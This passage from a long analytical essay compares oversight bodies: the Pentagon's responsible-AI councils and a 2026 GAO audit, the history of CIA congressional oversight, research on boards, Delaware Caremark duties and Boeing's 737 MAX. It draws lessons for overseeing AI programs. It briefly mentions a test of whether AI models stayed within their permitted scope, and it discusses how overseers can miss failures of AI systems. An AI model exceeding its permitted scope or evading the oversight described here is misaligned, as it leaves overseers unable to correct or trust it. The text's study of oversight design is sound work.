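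The council began to lapse a year before Hegseth's memorandum, so his push for speed did not cause the lapse. The council had no charter saying how often it should meet and depended on an understaffed division, and these problems seem to have been the cause. The steering committee does have a minimum number of meetings, set by Congress. But it has no staff of its own, so others must write its papers and arrange for its thirteen senior officials to meet.

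By February 2026 the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, Oliverio reported, and 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, or 126 for each person in the division, though the services also have their own responsible AI staff. The count of incomplete lines of effort is a crude measure because it gives a missing training course the same weight as a missing test procedure. The vacancies are more worrying because officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill them while the office was restructuring.

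The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Those four projects were not necessarily safer, because their teams may have looked less hard. Four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects cannot represent the whole department, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that some were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

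GAO's own work shows how slowly outside review can reach the people who need it. The auditors collected survey answers between June and August 2025 and published them in October 2026, although they updated the project summaries through March 2026. The council had already been meeting again for more than a year when they published their finding about it. An audit like this can explain why a review body failed, but it arrives too late to help that body decide which model needs attention in a given month.

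GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The department agreed by email. NPR confirmed that the department had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, too early to tell much about whether it will.

Renaming the AI office has made it harder for outsiders to find out who runs what. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website now lists only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent that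 the previous director had left that job and several other senior posts were empty.

The new name does not change the law, and Stanley said existing programs would continue without interruption. A former Pentagon official told Vincent that new leaders often reorganise an office, but the official thought removing the names damaged trust. A congressional staffer with a concern about Maven can still ask the department who is in charge, but a contractor or soldier who wants to report a problem will find that harder. Overseers who rely on such people to raise alarms need them to know whom to contact.

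### Reports to Congress that AI helps to write

Congress receives a great deal of information from the Pentagon. It required 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in *Pentagon officials say AI use in the agency has increased by 1,775%*. If all 1,400 fell due in one year, legislators and their staff would receive between five and six every working day. Requiring another report takes a legislator very little effort, but officials have to write it and congressional staff have to find the important facts in it.

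Some Pentagon officials now use AI to draft the reports Congress requires. At the Hudson Institute on 12 June 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described giving an AI tool all the relevant papers and having it draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) quotes his remarks and describes how another official, Jacob Glassman, told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a required report and do the best it could.

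All 1,400 reports would occupy about 140 people full time at 200 hours each, but only three or four people at five hours each. Michael's example may not be typical, but even a much smaller saving could improve oversight if the department used the time to report more often. At five hours each, four quarterly updates to Congress would take 20 hours, a tenth of the time he said one report used to take.

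Whether Congress loses anything depends on how staff spent the 200 hours. If most went to phrasing and formatting, the change is a gain. But writing a report can also involve calling program offices, noticing that two figures disagree and asking why. An AI draft based on the existing papers will have the same gaps as those papers, unless somebody still calls the offices. Congress might do better to require fewer reports and ask for the underlying data with each one, so its own staff could check a few claims.

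### Whether delay is the greater risk

Hegseth justifies speed by arguing that the United States is in a military AI race. He wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech at SpaceX that month, quoted by NPR, he complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Careful review at home will not protect American soldiers if an adversary gets better models to its troops first.

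Fast updates can also make systems safer. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its permitted scope far more reliably than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A committee that took three months to approve the newer model would have kept the less reliable one in use. Senior officials who watch monthly demonstrations can also notice a struggling project sooner than a board that reads about it quarterly.

Critics reply that careful testing is part of making AI useful in war. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI, because good testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do. The Pentagon's 2022 plan similarly argued that people adopt AI faster when they trust it. This reasoning is persuasive for a tool that soldiers can choose to ignore, but less so when a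 test takes ten weeks and the target is 30 days, because the department then has to give up either some speed or some assurance.

Hegseth's strategy also removes an outside check. He told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, so that vendors' usage policies would not restrict lawful military applications. Elected governments have a good argument for making such decisions themselves, but the department then has to rely more on its own reviewers to notice when a model is unreliable for a lawful use.

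Nobody outside the department has the figures to settle which risk is greater, and the department would not get all of them from the memorandum's monthly measures either. Those measures can show that a slow approval delayed a project by six weeks, but not that a fast one led to a dozen false identifications, unless someone adds a count of errors. Since the reports already go to the Deputy Secretary every month, adding that count should not slow deployment much. Congress may require something similar. As of July 2026, both the House and Senate drafts of the next defence act included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

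## The US intelligence committees: from occasional briefings to permanent staff

Congress has overseen the Central Intelligence Agency since 1947. For the first 28 years, a few senior members occasionally met the agency's director and mostly believed what he told them. Since the mid-1970s, two committees have had full-time staff, a legal right to information and access to the agency's files. They learn far more than their predecessors did, though the agency and the president still have a lot of control over when they learn it.

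### Overseers who would rather not know

In the late 1940s, the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber took on oversight of the new CIA more or less by default. Each chairman formed an informal subcommittee of a few colleagues he trusted. According to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008, the Senate Armed Services subcommittee had five members in 1951 and met once that year. One or two senior aides supported it on top of their other work. Subcommittees usually kept no transcripts. They had nowhere to store secrets, so members gave their documents and even their own notes back to the CIA.

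Meetings became more common in the 1960s. The CIA met its four subcommittees nine times in 1964 and 34 times in 1965. But the Senate Armed Services subcommittee held no meetings in 1971, the year a senator publicly acknowledged the CIA's secret war in Laos.

The CIA often wanted more oversight than it got, partly because its leaders feared that Congress would otherwise create a stronger committee. Walter Pforzheimer, who handled the agency's relations with Congress, recalled that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen." At the Senate's only hearing on the CIA's budget in 1958, the members asked nothing about its operations, tactics or finances. A House aide wondered why the agency wanted more meetings when it always got the money it asked for.

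Some members of Congress preferred not to know what the CIA was doing. In 1956, Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a joint committee with its own professional staff. During the debate, he asked Senator Leverett Saltonstall how often the existing subcommittees heard from the CIA. Saltonstall said at least twice a year in one committee and once in the other, and explained that questions might produce information "which I personally would rather not have". The Senate rejected Mansfield's plan by 59 votes to 27. Principal-agent models usually assume that the principal wants to know what the agent is doing, but Saltonstall didn't, and a company director who could be blamed for ignoring a known risk may not want to either.

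Even when members received early notice, they did little with it. In January and March 1961, CIA director Allen Dulles told two House subcommittees about the agency's plans to land Cuban exiles in Cuba. A CIA memo recorded that the second group "seemed satisfied". The landing at the Bay of Pigs failed in April. Snider found a record of only one member of Congress who objected beforehand, Senator William Fulbright, whom President Kennedy had told separately. The subcommittees had weeks to act but no staff who could test whether the plan would work. Good staff might not have stopped the landing, since the president had approved it too, but they could have asked harder questions.

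The system failed more seriously in 1973. The CIA had compiled 693 pages on its own questionable activities, including opening mail, watching Americans and giving drugs to people without their knowledge. William Colby, whom the president had nominated as director, told four senior members of Congress about the file, later known as the "Family Jewels". Three of them accepted his assurance that the activities had ended. The fourth, Representative Lucien Nedzi, read the file but took no further action in his subcommittee. Nedzi was unusually diligent, and Snider attributes part of his difficulty to the lack of precedent for what Congress should do. About a year and a half later, in December 1974, the *New York Times* reported many of the activities on its front page.

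### What the Church Committee changed

In January 1975 the Senate voted 82–4 to create an investigating committee under Senator Frank Church. The Senate appointed none of the leaders of the old subcommittees to it. Over 15 months the Church Committee held 126 formal hearings and conducted more than 800 interviews.

The Church Committee's methods mattered as much as the amount of work it did. Congress had normally asked the director to explain. The committee's staff asked for the documents and questioned employees, as Watergate investigators had done on a smaller scale. This let the staff compare the director's account with the files.

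The committee concluded that the CIA had sometimes broken the law and violated Americans' rights. It also rejected its chairman's description of the agency as a "rogue elephant", and found that the CIA had generally responded to direction from the executive branch. This made the old overseers look worse, because they had failed to supervise an agency that responded to supervision. The committee said the overseers' very limited knowledge had allowed many of the abuses, and it recommended a permanent committee.

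The House's investigation, under Representative Otis Pike, went badly. His staff gave the CIA one day to comment on a 338-page draft. The House voted to suppress the report, but somebody leaked it and a newspaper published it. Partly because of these problems, the House did not create its permanent committee until July 1977, more than a year after the Senate created its own.

| | Senate Armed Services subcommittee, early 1950s | Senate intelligence committee, 1976 | House intelligence committee, 1977 |
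|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 3–5 | 15 | 13 |
| Staff | One or two aides with other duties | 50 within two years | 20 within two years |
| Organisation of staff | Borrowed from the full committee | One staff serving both parties | Separate staff for each party |
| Limit on members' service | None | Eight years | Six years |

Both new committees had secure offices where they could keep classified papers. The Senate also barred its committee's leaders from leading a major standing committee at the same time. The chairmen who previously oversaw the CIA had been responsible for the whole Defense Department, and the CIA was too small to get much of their attention. Officials on the Pentagon's AI steering committee likewise have other duties that leave them little time for AI.

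### The duty to keep the committees informed

In 1976 the Senate said it expected intelligence agencies to keep its committee "fully and currently informed", but the wording was not binding. President Carter ordered agencies to do so in 1978, and Congress made it law in the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980. The duty covers significant failures and "significant anticipated activities", so the committees should hear about important plans before agencies carry them out, though they cannot veto an activity. Agencies must also provide any document that a committee requests. They may take precautions when sharing a very sensitive document, but they cannot withhold it to protect sources and methods.

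The agency still has to decide what counts as significant. In 1984 the press reported that the CIA had helped to mine harbours in Nicaragua. Director William Casey insisted that he had told both committees. The Senate committee's leaders said that he had either not mentioned the mining or not drawn enough attention to it. Casey apologised grudgingly and agreed to supply a "scope paper" with each authorisation, describing the planned activities and their risks. A written paper was an improvement on a spoken briefing, in which one important sentence is easy to miss or to deny.

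A decade later, the CIA found a better way to decide what to report. In 1991 it had learned of an allegation that one of its sources in the Guatemalan military was involved in the death of an American. It had several opportunities to tell the committees before 1995 but did not. Investigators found no evidence that the source had been involved, and a White House board concluded that the failure to notify the committees was inadvertent. The CIA still disciplined 12 employees, two of whom had to retire.

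From 1996, the director required each part of the agency to review its operations regularly for anything the committees should know, and to send him the results in writing. Snider reports that the committees then received far more notices than before. An AI program could easily copy this procedure, which doesn't rely on a busy manager to remember that the overseers might care about a failed test. It also moves some responsibility to the overseers. John Moseman, who had run the CIA's congressional office, said that once the committees had a notice in writing, they could no longer claim that nobody had told them. A committee that receives 200 notices a year needs staff to pick out the important ones.

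### How Iran-contra exposed the gaps

The rules are stricter for covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the US government tries to influence events while hiding its role. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the president to approve each operation personally in a "finding" that it was important to national security, and to report it to six congressional committees. The 1980 act limited the reports to the two intelligence committees. The president was expected to notify them in advance. If he did not, he had to explain why and inform them "in a timely fashion", which Congress did not define.

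In November 1986, a Lebanese magazine revealed that the United States had been supplying arms to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages. President Reagan had authorised the CIA to support the sales and had not told either committee for at least ten months. The attorney general then announced that $12 million from the sales had gone to buy supplies for the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had forbidden the government to help in this way.

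Better oversight of the CIA alone would not have uncovered the whole affair. National Security Council staff in the White House ran the operation, and the intelligence committees had no jurisdiction over them. Few people at the CIA knew about it, and investigators found no documents showing that any CIA officer had specifically known about the diversion of money. An AI committee could have the same blind spot if it oversees the office that buys models while another office builds and runs its own.

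The congressional investigators recommended that presidents report every finding within 48 hours, without exception. The Justice Department argued that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over timing. After about four years of disagreement, including a veto, Congress and the first President Bush compromised in 1991. Findings now had to be in writing and identify any other agency, private party or foreign government that would take part, and the president could no longer sign them retroactively.

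The new law kept the words "in a timely fashion". The accompanying report defined this as "within a few days", but a president could still claim constitutional authority to wait longer. So the reforms made it much harder to dispute what a president had authorised, but the deadline remained weak. Even a firm 48-hour rule would probably be ignored by people willing to hide covert actions from Congress entirely. Oliver North, the White House aide who ran the operation, testified that he and Casey had planned a private organisation to do this, though Casey had died and could not confirm or deny it.

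### Briefings for eight leaders

The 1980 act also let presidents limit notice to a smaller group. That spring, Carter had sent a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees first, and it failed. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested this option "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

The "Gang of Eight" consists of the chair and the senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) explains that the president may limit notice of a covert action to these eight when "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make this essential. If he does, he must notify them before the operation begins. If he gives no advance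 notice, he must later inform the full committees, not only the eight. A company could adopt a similar rule for serious AI incidents by telling the board's chair immediately and the other directors by a fixed date.

Members who attend have complained that they can do little with what they hear. Representative Jane Harman, who had been one of the eight, said in 2006 that they could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* notes that the bar on telling colleagues seems to be a convention rather than a binding rule. The senators who sponsored the 1980 act intended the eight to decide when the full committees should be told, and expected the committees to write procedures for this. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the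 committees' rules. According to members, any that exist were adopted because the executive branch insisted.

Agencies also give some briefings to only the four leaders of the two intelligence committees. These cover sensitive activities other than covert action, mainly intelligence collection. Cumming (2009), in *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, notes that the committees' staff directors sometimes attend and that the briefings have no basis in statute.

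None of the eight can veto an operation. A member can raise objections with the president or the other leaders, and an administration might reconsider if several of them do. The leaders can also try to cut off funding. The CIA usually pays for a new covert action from a contingency fund that Congress refills each year, so they could urge their committees not to refill it. But they would struggle to persuade colleagues to withhold money from a program their colleagues have never heard of. A leader who stays silent may also seem to have consented, although she had no chance to ask a lawyer whether the program was legal.

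Congress tightened the rules in 2010 by requiring the president to give written reasons for a restricted briefing. Within 180 days, he must either open the information to every member of the two committees or explain to them all why he is still withholding it. This is valuable because the other members learn that something exists, but 180 days is a long time in AI. A program that replaces its model every month would have used six models by then.

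### The agencies' case for secrecy

Intelligence agencies have good reason to limit who knows their secrets, because a leak can get a source killed or ruin an operation. Dulles told President Eisenhower in 1955 that if a permanent congressional staff probed the CIA's work, foreign governments would doubt that the United States could keep secrets and would stop sharing theirs. Before the 1970s reforms, 10 or 12 members of Congress had access to CIA information at any one time. The two new committees had 28 members between them and soon about 70 staff.

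Some evidence supports his concern. Snider found almost no record of leaks from the early subcommittees, but in 1974 Representative Michael Harrington used a House rule to read Colby's secret testimony about Chile and then leaked its substance. The Pike report leaked two years later. Still, Dulles seems to have been too pessimistic about permanent committees. They adopted security rules at least as strict as the executive branch's, and Snider says the agencies' confidence in them grew.

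Supporters of restricted briefings say that they protect the most sensitive operations while still involving Congress. This argument is persuasive for a rescue mission that will be over in a week, but weaker for a program that continues for years, because the members left out of the briefings cannot check whether the program is legal or working. AI developers similarly need to protect the details of a security flaw that attackers could exploit. Without sharing those details, they can usually tell overseers that the flaw exists, how serious it is and when they expect to fix it.

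### The CIA detention program

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used brutal methods to interrogate some of them. It briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees on these methods years before it told the other members.

The legal basis for restricting the briefings was doubtful. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence under President Obama, told the Senate committee that the detention program was not a covert action. The Federation of American Scientists noted that, if so, the CIA should not have used the Gang of Eight procedure for it, and pointed to an apparent conflict in the public record. The excluded members were best placed to challenge the restriction, but they did not know enough to do so.

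The Senate committee's staff later reconstructed the program from millions of pages of CIA records, and the committee published a summary of their study in December 2014. Reading 500 pages each working day, one person would need about eight years to get through a million pages. Neither the senators nor the aides who served the early subcommittees could have attempted a study of this size.

The study also showed how much the overseers depended on the agency. Committee staff read the records in a CIA facility on CIA-provided computers, and CIA employees searched those computers during a dispute over documents the staff had obtained. If a review body's analysts work on the program's systems, managers can see what they are reading and may be able to remove files. An AI committee should have its own copies of important logs, or at least a record of who has changed the originals.

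In its rebuttal, the CIA admitted serious mistakes in running the program but rejected some of the study's main conclusions, including that the agency had systematically misled Congress and others. Critics objected that the staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. This is a fair criticism, because documents can leave out what people knew and why they acted. But officers have an interest in defending their decisions, and records written at the time are often harder to explain away than memories a decade later. The larger problem is that the program had ended years before the summary appeared, so the staff's detailed account to Congress came too late to change how the CIA treated its prisoners.

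### What permanent staff and inspectors general add

Much of the value of standing staff comes from routine work, such as reading budget documents, visiting programs and remembering what an official promised last year. In the late 1980s, after Iran-contra, the Senate committee created a small audit staff to examine covert action programs while they were running. An investigation like the detention study takes years, but an auditor checking a current program can report a problem while the committee can still act on it.

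Permanent staff may still be too few for a crisis. To investigate the September 11 attacks, the two committees hired a separate team of 25, who reviewed more than 500,000 pages and interviewed over 300 people. A small permanent staff with money to hire specialists quickly would probably oversee an AI program better than a large one whose technical knowledge goes out of date.

Everyone the Senate committee hires needs a security clearance that meets the executive branch's standards. The director of central intelligence could comment on candidates but not reject them. Waiting for clearances can slow hiring, which would be a particular problem if the committee suddenly needed an expert on a new kind of model.

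Turnover weakened both committees too. Congress had set term limits so that members would not grow too close to the agencies, but the limits forced members out just as they were becoming effective. In 1984 Senator Barry Goldwater warned that nine or ten members of the Senate committee could leave at once. Some members did not try to master the subject because they knew they would never lead the committee. Committee leaders had also chosen most of the staff, who often left when they did. The Senate abolished its limit in 2004. To maintain both experience and independence, a review body could rotate a few members each year and keep its staff in place.

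An inspector general works inside an agency and investigates waste, abuse and illegal conduct. The CIA has had one since 1952, but at first the inspector general's reports were internal. After Iran-contra, Congress passed a 1989 law creating a more independent office. The president appoints the inspector general, and the Senate confirms the choice. The intelligence committees receive a report twice a year, can request others, and must be told if the inspector general investigates the director.

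The director can still stop an investigation, but must tell the committees. This is a useful compromise between secrecy and independence. An AI developer could give its head of safety a similar protection, so that executives could overrule a warning about a model but the board would automatically learn of it.

Inspectors general have better access than committee staff, who work at the Capitol rather than on site as some nuclear and bank supervisors do. Oversight also depends on people inside the agency coming forward. Under a 1998 law, an employee can take a complaint to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and pass it to the committees through the director. If the inspector general doesn't forward it, the employee may approach the committees, but must first tell the agency's management. This requirement protects secrets and gives managers a chance to respond,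 but it may deter employees who fear their managers.

Congress has since extended this kind of oversight. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Halchin and Kaiser, 2012) describes a 2010 law that created an inspector general for all the intelligence agencies and others for four parts of the Defense Department, and clarified when GAO may examine intelligence work. The committees had not always welcomed GAO's help. By 1984 they saw GAO as a potential competitor, and they supported the CIA when it insisted that GAO obtain information through the committees.

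### Why the committees remain weak

Amy Zegart argues that Congress is responsible for much of the weakness of intelligence oversight. She says members gain few votes from intelligence work, and Congress has made the problem worse by adopting rules that keep members from becoming experts and dividing power over the budget between committees. Her interest-group figures support the point about votes, as the effects of term limits do the point about expertise.

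Electoral incentives do not fully explain how closely Congress oversaw the CIA. The members who joined the new committees in the 1970s had no more to gain from voters than their predecessors, yet they examined the agency much more closely. They had more time for the job, a staff and a legal claim to documents. This suggests that better arrangements can partly make up for weak motivation, which is encouraging for boards and steering groups whose members never face voters.

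The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks was harsher, calling congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in 2004. It wanted Congress either to merge the two committees or to let each one both authorise and fund programs, but Congress did neither. In 2011 a group led by the commission's former chairs said oversight was still dysfunctional. Halchin and Kaiser show that this judgement also covered homeland security, where scores of committees had overlapping jurisdictions, so it may overstate the problem for the CIA.

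Fragmented oversight also has defenders. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) records the argument that involving more committees spreads knowledge of secret programs more widely in Congress. Snider adds that an agency with two overseers can appeal to one when the other treats it unfairly, and that each committee has a reason to avoid looking less informed than the other. But the argument for several overseers is weaker when one can restore money that another has deliberately cut, a practice Zegart's interviewees complained about.

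Snider suspects that the commission was mainly reacting to partisan conflict. The Senate had tried to limit such conflict from the start. The majority party has only one more seat on the committee than the minority, and the vice-chair comes from the minority. In 2004 the Senate gave each member money for a personal aide on the committee's staff and split the staffing budget 60–40 between the majority and the minority. The House allowed its majority a larger advantage. These rules help the minority learn about a problem, but the majority still has the votes to decide what to investigate.

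*After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. They will therefore take control of the committees in the new Congress. After January, the same staff, with the same legal access, may look into quite different subjects.

### Missing reports in 2025 and 2026

Recent events suggest that even established reporting can stop when Congress most needs it. In *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, Banco and Landay (2026) reported for Reuters that legislators and their staff briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Two people familiar with the matter said this happened in the days after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

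Two unnamed sources are limited evidence, and the interruptions do not show that the administration broke the rules on covert action, which require separate notice. But the timing is worrying because Congress had to judge two major military operations with less information than usual. Two officials also told Banco and Landay that the CIA had stopped writing joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the group that combines the agencies' views, after a conflict with Gabbard's office. If so, Congress has fewer assessments to request, whatever its rights to documents.

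Permanent staff can spot a missing report sooner. An aide who expects a report every morning will notice by noon that it has not come and can call the agency to ask why, whereas a committee that meets quarterly could go weeks without realising that anything was missing.

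## Corporate boards: studies of what directors know, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Company directors have more power over a program than the intelligence committees do, since they can dismiss the CEO and stop a product. But they usually have no staff of their own, and the CEO's team decides what goes into the papers they receive. Reformers have mainly responded by putting more independent directors on boards, who neither work for the company nor do business with it. Whether this helps seems to depend on how much those directors can find out.

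### Why a tougher board may hear less

A board both advises and monitors the CEO. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) models what happens when the same people do both jobs. A CEO who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to overrule him.

In the model, a company chooses a project, represented by a number y, which could be the amount of testing to do before launching a product. The best choice for shareholders is ε, which lies between 0 and 1. The CEO prefers a little less, ε − g. He also gets a private benefit, b, from making the decision himself, because losing control would damage his authority and reputation. The shareholders' loss is (y − ε)², so it grows faster the further y is from ε.

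Nobody knows ε at the start. The CEO knows which products the company could realistically launch, and the board needs to know this to work out how much testing is right. With probability c, only the CEO has this information, and he decides whether to share it. The board then chooses how hard to monitor, expressed as π, the probability that it takes over the decision. If the board doesn't take over, it advises the CEO, who decides.

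Even a well-informed board gives vague advice. The CEO knows that the directors want more testing than he does, so he would discount any exact figure as an exaggeration. If g = 0.1, the most they can credibly tell him is whether ε is above or below 0.3. This still reduces his uncertainty about ε, measured by the variance σ², from 1/12 (about 0.083) to 0.031.

Independent directors find monitoring easier because their careers don't depend on the CEO. If I measures the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1, the model gives:

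π = I(σ² + g²) if the board has the information

π = Ig² if it does not

An informed board monitors harder because it would make a better decision if it took control. With g = 0.1, it monitors about four times as hard. The CEO therefore shares his information only if:

(1/12 − σ²) + Iσ²(σ² − b) ≥ 0

The first term is the value of better advice. The second is the effect of closer monitoring, which is negative for him whenever b is larger than σ².

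Suppose b = 3 and the board is fully independent. If the CEO shares, his chance of losing control rises from 1% to about 4%. This costs him about 0.09, while the better advice is worth only about 0.05, so he keeps quiet. If the board's independence is 0.57, the cost falls to about 0.05 and he is just willing to share. When only the CEO has the information, the results are:

| | Independence of 0.57 | Independence of 1 |
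|---|---|---|
| CEO shares his information | Yes | No |
| Chance that the board takes control | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Shareholders' expected loss | 0.040 | 0.093 |

The tougher board takes control less often because it knows too little to use control well. Shareholders lose more than twice as much as with the friendlier board. If the directors could get the information without the CEO half the time, the tougher board's expected loss would fall to 0.066, still more than the friendlier board's.

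These numbers exaggerate the case for friendly boards. Even a fully independent and informed board takes control only 4% of the time here, so shareholders give up little by choosing a weaker one. They would give up more if monitoring were easier. In the model, full independence is best when the CEO doesn't much mind losing control, because he then shares what he knows anyway. It can also be best when he minds so much that only a very weak board could get him to talk, if the directors can often learn the facts without him.

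Adams and Ferreira point out that part-time directors may not know what information they need, which makes it hard to punish a CEO for withholding it. They suggest having separate groups advise and monitor the CEO instead. In several European countries, a supervisory board monitors the executives, and the model implies that a CEO has no reason to withhold information from a separate group that only advises. An audit committee partly separates the two jobs within a single board. The managers of the benefits program might tell an advisory panel about doubts they would hide from the committee that controls their budget. But if the panel passed everything on to the committee, the managers would soon stop telling the panel about their doubts.

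In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong and his colleagues studied companies that had to add independent directors and found that transparency generally improved. They concluded that companies can adjust their transparency to suit what a board needs to know. This weakens the case for friendly boards, but a CEO can be more open with investors, for example by publishing better accounts, and still not tell the board about a worrying test.

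### When outside directors help

Researchers have trouble measuring the effect of independent directors because companies don't choose their boards at random. A company in trouble may add outsiders, which makes outsiders look harmful. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids much of this problem by studying changes that regulators forced on companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. The stock exchanges then required independent majorities on most boards.

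Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that adding outside directors improved performance where outsiders could easily learn about the company, and made it worse where learning was hard. A 2007 draft of their study explains the method and gives preliminary figures. The sample covered 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. The researchers judged how hard each company was to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how wrong the analysts' earnings forecasts were and how much the forecasts differed.

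In 2000, 36% of the companies did not meet the later rule on audit committees. Over the next five years, these companies raised their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than the others did. The researchers used this difference to estimate what happens when the share rises by ten points:

| Cost of learning about the company | Return on assets | Market value relative to assets | Stock return, 2000–2005 |
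|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.9 points higher | 19% higher | 88 points higher |
| High | 3.9 points lower | 31% lower | 69 points lower |

The average board had ten members, so a ten-point rise means one more outsider. I find it hard to believe that one director could add 88 points to a company's stock return, so I put much more weight on the direction of these effects than on their size.

 

The causal claim also assumes that noncompliance affected performance only through the board. That assumption could be wrong if the companies that had to change their boards also found the rest of the new law more burdensome. Still, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of companies. The result may also explain why earlier studies found no clear benefit from outsiders, since gains at some companies roughly cancelled out losses at others.

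Companies seem to have partly understood this already. In 1996, the share of independent directors was 6.9 percentage points higher at the companies that were easiest to understand than at those that were hardest. By 2005, after the new rules, the gap had narrowed to 2 points.

Analysts' forecasts show how well outsiders understand a company's earnings, which may have little to do with how well they understand its AI. Dozens of analysts can follow an AI developer without knowing anything about its unreleased models. If the finding applies to AI developers, they should make their systems easier for directors to examine before adding more outsiders to the board, or at least at the same time.

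### Minutes and meeting counts

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the board minutes of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake, and coded what the directors discussed and decided. About 67% of the issues involved supervising management. Managers offered only one option on 99% of issues, and boards disagreed with the CEO 2.5% of the time.

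The low rate of disagreement does not prove that the directors were passive, because managers may have dropped proposals they expected the board to reject. The directors also asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on about 8%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted against the CEO's position. But a board that sees one option can only accept it, reject it or ask for another, and directors who don't know the subject will struggle to think of an alternative. The study describes a few partly state-owned companies and does not show that any of these habits affected company performance.

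Vafeas (1999), in *Board Meeting Frequency and Firm Performance*, studied 307 companies from 1990 to 1994 and found that those whose boards met more often had lower market values. Boards generally met more after the share price had fallen, so this finding doesn't mean that meetings destroy value. Operating performance improved after years in which boards met unusually often, especially at companies that had been doing badly. The extra meetings may have helped, but companies often recover somewhat from a bad year anyway.

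Both results are correlations. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach argued more broadly in a 2008 survey that many board studies reflect how companies select directors as well as what those directors achieve. Vafeas's finding is still useful as a description of how boards tend to step up their oversight once a problem shows in the share price. A dangerous flaw in a product can exist for years before that happens.

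### The legal duty in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have decided how much effort directors must make to stay informed. The standard comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after federal investigations into its payments to doctors. According to *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a guide for boards by the law firm Akin Gump, directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it.

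Shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith. Delaware lets companies protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so a board that made an honest but poor attempt at oversight is usually safe. *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, a note by the law firm Sidley, repeats the courts' description of the claim as possibly the most difficult in corporate law.

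*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more specific. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A lower court dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings that never appeared in the board's minutes.

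Blue Bell replied that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations. The court found this insufficient. Because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, the directors themselves had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. Sidley notes that the courts later applied the same principles to a drug company that had not complied with federal regulations and an auto parts company that had not monitored its financial reporting.

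In 1956, Senator Saltonstall said he would rather not know what the CIA was doing. *Marchand* makes that attitude more dangerous for a company director, at least on the company's most important risks, because having no way to learn about them can be evidence of bad faith. Directors' duty to monitor these risks doesn't extend to government bodies such as the Pentagon's steering committee.

### What reached Boeing's board

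On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time and had left it out of the pilots' manual.

Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let their main claim go ahead. At this stage, a judge has to assume that the shareholders' specific allegations are true, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn did not decide whether they were. The shareholders could base their allegations on more than 600,000 pages of internal records that Boeing had already given them. If the board had regularly discussed safety, those records should have shown it.

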